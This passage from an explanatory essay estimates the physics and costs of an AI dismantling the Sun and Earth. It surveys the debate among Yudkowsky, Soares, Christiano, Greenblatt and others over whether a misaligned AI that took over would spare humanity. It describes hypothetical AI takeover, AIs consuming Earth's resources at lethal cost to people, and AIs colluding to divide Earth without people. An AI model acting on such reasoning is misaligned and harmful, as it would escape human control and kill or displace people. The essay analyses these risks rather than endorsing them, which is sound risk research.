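which is what the outer shell could have done alone. Wright finds that with less than ideal engines, the inner shell actually reduces the total.

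This result assumes that each operation uses the least energy physics allows. Wright notes that nesting might still make sense for computers that use far more than this minimum, if colder conditions don't reduce the energy they need. They would then benefit from nesting as factories and habitats do. The table shows Wright's example of five shells, with masses calculated at Bradbury's 1 kg per square metre.

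| Temperature (K) | Radius (AU) | Mass (kg) | Comparison | Useful work added (share of solar output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 7 × 10^21 | 2% of Mercury | 83% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 8 × 10^23 | 14% of Earth | 70% |
| 100 | 16 | 7 × 10^25 | 11 Earths | 67% |
| 30 | 170 | 8 × 10^27 | 3 times all the planets | 70% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 7 × 10^29 | A third of the Sun | 67% |

Mercury and Mars have enough mass for the first two shells. The third would take nearly six times the mass of all the rocky planets, so anyone building it would have a use for Earth and would still need much more. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) also concluded, in the undergraduate physics paper *Matrioshka Brain*, that the structure would need more resources than are available. Thinner radiators would reduce all these masses in proportion.

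Nearly all of the mass is in the radiators. Bradbury estimates that Mercury or the Moon alone has enough mass for tiny computers that could use the Sun's entire output, though either might lack the right elements.

Large spheres also make slow computers, because a signal takes almost two hours to cross one with a radius of 6.5 AU. Toohey mentions a planet-sized alternative, the Jupiter brain, which has less capacity but shorter delays. A signal could cross a computer the size of Earth in 0.04 seconds. A builder that cared most about speed might turn Earth into a computer without lifting any of it into space, which would be no better for life on the surface than taking the planet apart.

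### Taking the Sun

*On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, treats the planets as a minor part of the available matter. The Sun holds more than 99% of the solar system's mass, and the next star is over four light-years away. Taylor expects advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years, and considers that timeline conservative.

The argument relies on a limit, worked out by the physicist Seth Lloyd, that the number of operations any object can perform per second is at most proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow fast computing without using up energy at a matching rate. If so, computing power would depend mainly on the amount of matter available, and most of the solar system's matter is in the Sun.

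Taylor argues that a single agent making the decision might avoid steps that are hard to undo, but it could always turn the machines into something else later, whereas the Sun burns fuel all the time. If many agents were competing, those with more machines would have an advantage. Taylor adds that Earth's matter would probably provide more than enough computing to work out how to take the Sun.

The date is the weakest part. The Sun's binding energy equals about 20 million years of its output, so removing half of its mass in 10,000 years would take around 1,300 times the Sun's power, even with perfect efficiency. One reader objected that the essay barely argued for its claim that AI could work so fast. Taylor replied that the matter only has to be rearranged, not burned, and that intelligence can speed things up enormously, but this doesn't explain where the power would come from.

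Another reader suggested fusing hydrogen taken from the Sun. That would supply enough energy, since fusing one kilogram releases enough to lift about 3,000 more off the Sun's surface. But nobody knows how to build a reactor that fuses ordinary hydrogen. The reader imagined reactors that weigh 1,000 tonnes and produce 10^11 W each, several hundred times as much power per kilogram as Shubov's turbines. Supplying 1,300 times the Sun's output would still take reactors totalling about four-fifths of Earth's mass.

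At that speed, the process would almost certainly sterilize Earth. If 1% of the power leaked out evenly as heat, Earth would receive thirteen times as much energy as it now gets from the Sun.

Reversible computing may not remove the need for power either. Wright notes that even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them produces heat. Its speed would still depend on how quickly its radiators could shed that heat.

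Other replies argued that nobody needs to dismantle the Sun to reach other galaxies. Launching probes takes only six hours of sunlight, and even a hundred times as much could be collected in less than a month. This persuaded one participant who had seen delay as a serious loss. Another estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the reachable universe, and thought this far too little to justify overriding people who want to keep the Sun and Earth. Others replied that future people might willingly trade the Sun for far greater wealth and an artificial light in the sky.

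If Taylor is right about the motive, a builder that wanted the Sun's matter would have strong reason to take Earth's first, even though Earth would add almost nothing to the total. The Sun contains more than 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, but lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting one off Earth.

### Stripping the crust

Life on Earth would end long before anyone reached the core. The crust weighs about 2.7 × 10^22 kg, less than half a percent of the planet. By the formula in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* for removing part of a planet, lifting all of it would take

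2.24 × 10^32 J × (1 − (1 − 0.0045)^(5/3)) ≈ 1.7 × 10^30 J

or slightly less than Mercury's whole binding energy. A complete swarm could collect this in about 73 minutes, and at 2,000 K the heat limit would allow the work in about 115 years. The crust weighs about 27 times as much as a complete swarm of iron film with struts at Mercury's distance. A builder who wanted only collectors would never need to go deeper.

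Much shallower mining would end farming and destroy the forests. The top ten metres of all the land on Earth weigh about 3 × 10^18 kg, and lifting them into space would take half a second of the Sun's output. Lifting the atmosphere and oceans together would take less than four minutes of that output.

Waste heat would do the damage even if the mines covered little ground. The oceans are at risk once industry releases about 3 × 10^16 W of heat. If launching rock released as much heat as the energy needed to lift it, launches would reach that level at about 480,000 tonnes per second. At that power, dismantling the whole planet would take about 240 million years. Even if launching produced only a hundredth as much heat, dismantling Earth in under about two million years would put the oceans at risk, unless the extra heat went straight into space.

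### Last, early or never

A builder that had no deadline and wanted to use the least energy to get rock would dismantle Earth last of the rocky planets if its swarm were close to the Sun. If it were building large radiators beyond Mars, it might dismantle Earth before Venus and Mercury.

The order would change much more if the builder were in a hurry. Each planet can be dismantled only as fast as its own surface sheds heat, so taking them apart one after another wastes time. A builder that needed all the rocky planets quickly would start on them all at the same time, and Earth would be the last to disappear.

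Earth's surface could be mined and built over much earlier, because industry is already here. An agent racing rivals, or trying to produce as much as possible within a few decades, would use the nearest ore and land before it had factories anywhere else. It would still have little reason to launch bulk material from Earth if it could mine the Moon, where escape takes only 1/22 as much energy per kilogram.

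Some goals would never require Earth's interior. An agent that wanted only sunlight, or only a fixed amount of computing, could get all it wanted with a small part of Mercury or the asteroid belt. An impatient agent might also leave the interior alone. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, material that became available only after 10,000 years would be worth practically nothing to it. Its impatience would not protect the surface, which it could use at once.

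A builder that wanted as much computing or memory as possible, and was willing to wait, would eventually want the whole planet. It would leave Earth alone only if it cared about something there, or expected to lose more by taking the planet than it would gain from 2% or 19% more computing.

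## Whether an AI indifferent to people would leave Earth alone

Writers on the risks of AI disagree about what would happen to Earth if a very capable AI took control of the world and cared little or nothing about people. Some expect it to go where energy and matter are more plentiful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, expect it to use Earth up. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that a very slight reason to do it might be enough. The disagreement is mainly about what the AI would want, but it also depends on how much Earth is worth to it.

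### The argument from abundance

An AI indifferent to people might leave Earth. It would not need air, water or mild weather, which are among the reasons people stay here. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI with thin collectors could build a complete swarm from asteroids.

*AI and planet Earth are incompatible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Moon would suit an AI better than Earth. The Moon has no weather or oceans and only a sixth of Earth's gravity. The essay concedes that an AI could cope with Earth's drawbacks, but "only at the cost of not doing something else". This is a good point while machines are scarce, because an AI with a thousand robots would send them where they achieved the most, and that might not be Earth.

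However, robots that build more robots don't stay scarce. The Moon receives about 1.3 × 10^16 W of sunlight. An AI that turned a quarter of that into power would have about 170 times what humanity uses now, or between seven and eight doublings. After that it could spread into open space and might ignore Earth for a long time. This abundance would be a reason to delay taking Earth but not to leave it alone for good, because the AI would eventually have machines to spare for any place that returned more than it took to exploit. Earth would be such a place if the AI wanted a bigger computer, since it could recover the energy needed to dismantle the planet in under two years.

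The argument also leaves out the first few years, when nearly all of the AI's industry would still be on Earth and its waste heat could put the oceans at risk.

People often ignore gains too small to be worth their attention, and an AI might ignore Earth's resources for the same reason. But such an AI might also ignore the damage its factories were doing to Earth.

### Why indifference would not protect Earth

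Soares (2023) replied in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can take both the Sun and Earth's living things. If it has no concern for people, it only has to consider whether living things hold more energy than it takes to collect them.

Soares recalled, without checking, that burning the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. Living things hold roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in land plants, and burning all of them would release about 2.2 × 10^22 joules. On land, this averages about seven days' sunlight, which is close to Soares's figure. The total could run the present human economy for about 37 years, so it might matter to an AI whose industry was still that small. A complete swarm would collect as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so an AI that burned the forests for fuel would probably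 do it early.

Soares adds that the AI could destroy life on Earth without touching it, because the planet would freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun. Earth would freeze only if the swarm's waste heat missed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Sable covers Earth with power plants and solar panels and sends out probes. The Spectator reports that the solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil before Sable goes into space.

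Doubling every hour, a single one-kilowatt generator would take about 45 hours to multiply into enough generators to put the oceans at risk. That doubling rate is much faster than even Forethought's eventual limit of days or weeks per doubling, but a slower industry could do the same damage in the same order.

The story is only an illustration, but *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, gives the AI consuming Earth for resources as the most likely outcome. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

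*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI that didn't care about people would almost never find that keeping them around was the best way to get what it wanted. People are symmetrical, but an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it wanted symmetrical people in particular, it would probably breed and farm them, as people do with chickens for eggs. The same reasoning applies to the planet. An AI that valued complicated chemistry could probably get more of it by rebuilding the biosphere than by leaving it alone.

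This argument is hard to fault if the AI has no concern for people, because any net gain would then be reason enough to use Earth, and Earth offers several. Christiano agrees that such an AI might kill people for resources, but considers other causes of death more likely. If the AI has even a little concern for people, its choice depends on how much it would lose by leaving Earth alone.

### Light, matter and delay

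An AI that spared Earth would have to let some sunlight reach it and leave its rock in place. It might also have to expand more slowly, because its industry would start on Earth. How much each of these matters to the AI depends on how far it intends to expand.

If it wants to reach other galaxies, delay costs it some of them. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away, and some that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how fast this happens. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, measured on a scale that takes out the expansion of space. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

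3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. The region holds about 20 billion galaxies, so a year's delay loses three or four of them and ten years' delay loses about 36. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but they would lose nearly the same proportion for each year of delay.

These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord notes that the limits would need recalculating if it didn't.

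An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share for a different reason. The Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years, so an AI that missed one year of its output would lose about one five-billionth of the total. The table compares what these two AIs would give up.

| What the AI gives up | AI that stays in the solar system | AI that reaches other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
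| Light through a moving gap in the swarm | 1.4 × 10^-5 of its power | About 10^-25 of its power |
| Earth's matter | Half the matter in the rocky planets, or 2% to 19% more computing | Less than 10^-26 of its matter |
| One year | 2 × 10^-10 of the remaining sunlight | 1.8 × 10^-10 of the galaxies |
| Ten years | 2 × 10^-9 of the remaining sunlight | 1.8 × 10^-9 of the galaxies |

Earth's matter is by far the largest thing that an AI staying in the solar system would give up by leaving Earth alone. If it cared slightly about people, it might leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, but it would have to care much more to leave Earth's matter unused, because that could mean giving up as much as half of its potential memory.

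An AI that can reach other galaxies would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, except through delay. By Ord's estimates, the Sun supplies about one part in 10^20 of the power such an AI could eventually collect. Giving up the Sun forever would lose it as much as setting out two thousandths of a second late. Leaving Earth's interior alone need not delay the AI, since its probes would need only a tiny fraction of the planet's mass, but protecting Earth's surface might delay it.

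### How long the AI would have to wait

In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He called climate damage from rapid industrialization a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

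Neither derives the figure, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose a careful AI stops expanding on Earth when its industry releases 1.5 × 10^14 W of heat, enough to warm the planet by about 0.2 °C. A careless one continues until the ground reaches 100 °C, at 4.4 × 10^17 W. The careful AI has to make those additional 11.5 doublings in space.

If industry grows just as fast in space, the careful AI loses almost no time. But suppose it takes twice as long to double there. Then the AI falls behind by 11.5 of the doubling times it would have had on Earth:

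| Doubling time on Earth | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 years | 2.4 × 10^-9 |
| 16 days | 6 months | 9 × 10^-11 |
| 1 hour | Half a day | 2 × 10^-13 |

Under this assumption, a delay of less than a month would require industry on Earth to double in under three days. A month therefore looks optimistic unless industry grows very quickly or does nearly as well in space as on Earth. But the length of the delay hardly matters to an AI that wants galaxies, since even 13 years would lose it only a few billionths of them.

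Sparing Earth would delay an AI least if its growth were very fast. In the story of Sable, where generators copy themselves every hour, the AI could spare the oceans by waiting less than a day. Christiano likewise thinks that the very rapid growth Yudkowsky and Soares expect would reduce the delay to hours or days.

An AI might have its own reasons to wait that long. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in five billion faster, or a successful launch that much more likely.

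### How much concern would be enough

Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources by killing everyone. By Ord's figures, a billionth corresponds to a delay of about five and a half years and a trillionth to about two days.

For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it.

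This comparison assumes that the AI would set aside a small share of its resources for people, perhaps a billionth. The loss from a year's delay would be well below that share. But an AI could instead choose whichever option has the highest total value by its own standards. Its concern for people would then protect them only if it outweighed the value of several whole galaxies, which is a lot even if those galaxies are a tiny fraction of what the AI has.

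An AI that valued one star as much as 1,000 human lives would delay its expansion by at most 23 minutes to keep people alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes proposed this example, thinking that such an AI would care enough about people to slow down for them. The AI would count killing all eight billion people as equal to losing eight million stars. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies hold between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so the AI would lose at least 5,800 of them for every second it waited.

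Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss from delay is what matters, and that it is very small. This makes sense when a civilization is deciding whether to spend a year preparing for the same journey. But it doesn't settle how an AI would weigh galaxies against people, because that depends entirely on what the AI values, even if we can calculate the number of galaxies from physics.

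Impatience would also change the result. Greenblatt notes that slight concern for people might not be enough if a month's delay made the AI lose more than a millionth of what it values. An AI would pass that threshold if it valued each year 0.0012% less than the one before. At 1% a year, it would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, tens of millions of times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would care less about distant rewards, so it would have less reason to seize power and might prefer to make a deal with people.

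An AI might also care slightly about people but never get around to acting on it. People and organizations seldom handle very low-priority goals well, even when those goals require few resources, though Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

Allowing for all this, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive after taking over, and about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be enough. The same reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. Such different guesses suggest that nobody has much evidence on the question.

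### Concern for people and concern for Earth

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI might pick up some preferences resembling human ones, but that these probably wouldn't lead it to look after people as they are. People who love nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly make changes to them.

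Many preferences could also look like concern for people until the AI had the power to act on them fully. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer to save matter. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions.

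Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation, he would still count that as killing them. On this point, the two sides disagree more about what an AI would care about than about how much it would care.

Another reader of Soares's post described a motive that might avoid the problem. An AI trained on human culture could learn to leave other beings alone, without wanting to create more of them or improve them. It would try not to harm the humans who already exist. Whether this protected Earth would depend on whether the AI respected the air, land and sunlight people need, as well as their bodies.

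People and Earth could easily have different fates. Greenblatt writes that an AI with very slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while preserving people only as computer copies might take around a trillionth. An AI willing to use only the smaller amount would not need the planet after making the copies. Greenblatt counts the copying as survival only if people consent to it or would accept it on reflection.

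His overall estimates are therefore of human deaths, many of them caused by industry. If misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict badly with their developers' intentions) take over, he expects about half of all people to die. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, with industrial expansion accounting for 15 of those percentage points. If some survivors would be living in shelters or computers, the chance that Earth would lose its oceans or sunlight must be higher than the chance of extinction from industry.

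### Someone else might pay

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if somebody rewarded it for doing so, but people would have little to offer it directly. Soares thinks an AI that could rearrange matter well enough would turn people into better trading partners instead of trading with them.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most plausible way for humanity to survive is for an AI to keep records of everyone and sell copies to a distant alien civilization, which might run them in a kind of zoo. This would not protect Earth, because the AI could make the records and then dismantle the planet.

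*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that an AI that expects to meet other powerful civilizations might treat its creators with restraint to show that it is stable and predictable. This could favour keeping people where they are, since a living planet would probably be better evidence of restraint than a set of stored brains. But the AI would have to think that those civilizations could check how it had treated its creators, and that they would care.

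Christiano also considers trade between parties that never meet. People who kept control of their own AIs elsewhere could simulate an AI that wrongly believed it had defeated humanity, and reward it if it behaved kindly. A real AI might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. Greenblatt takes this kind of argument seriously. Soares calls a related idea, that an AI should cooperate with distant strangers because similar minds would do the same, "mumbojumbo".

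Someone elsewhere in space who wanted Earth left alone could trade for it with a small share of their resources, because even a trillionth of an AI's resources would be enormous. But the AI near Earth would have to believe early enough that such a trading partner existed, because it might overheat Earth long before it met anyone in space.

### If several AIs are competing

So far this section has considered an AI with no rivals, which could wait without falling behind. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between AIs, in which moving a few days faster could give one of them a much larger share of everything.

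Suppose two AIs start with equally large industries, and one pauses to protect Earth while the other keeps growing. They divide whatever they eventually take in proportion to the size of their industries.

| Doubling time | Share after pausing for a month | Share after pausing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 49% | 36% |
| 16 days | 21% | One part in 7 million |

Faster growth shortens the delay caused by sparing Earth, so an AI with no rivals would lose less by sparing it. In a race, however, each day of delay sets an AI back further when growth is faster. An AI racing one equal rival would end up with a third of the total instead of half if it gave up even one doubling, whether that doubling took an hour or a year, and only a strong concern for Earth would justify that loss.

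An agreement among the AIs would avoid most of the loss from delay. If every AI accepted the same limit on heating Earth, none would fall behind, and together they would lose about one part in 5.5 billion for each year of delay. Even a single AI that cared about people, if it controlled a tenth of all resources, could compensate the others for a year's delay with less than two billionths of what it had.

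In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be very good at making agreements, because they could inspect one another's minds for honesty or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. They expect AIs to use these methods to divide Earth among themselves and leave people out. But the same methods would prevent the race that Christiano fears, so any AI that wanted to spare Earth would give up much less by doing so. If none wanted to, the agreement would only let them use up the planet without fighting over it.

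Kraus doubts that AIs would necessarily collude against people, since developers might align them well enough to prevent it, even if imperfectly. Some of the AIs might then oppose the takeover itself.

People might also be safe if the AIs relied on a shared system of property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that owners can be secure even if they are weak and do no useful work, because everyone relies on the same rules. Taking people's property would make the AIs' own property less secure. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that giving AIs property rights would make them more reluctant to revolt.

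Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and other farmers still do business with him. They also note that people did not respect the dodo's claims or, until fairly recently, the property of many other cultures. It is hard to predict which precedent AIs would follow, and a rule that protected weak owners early on might not last once it became easy to exclude them.

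Land ownership would only partly protect Earth. An AI could respect every property deed and still shade the planet with collectors in space, or heat it from power stations on land it had bought. People would also need a right to the sunlight headed for Earth and a limit on waste heat, and the AIs would have to enforce both.
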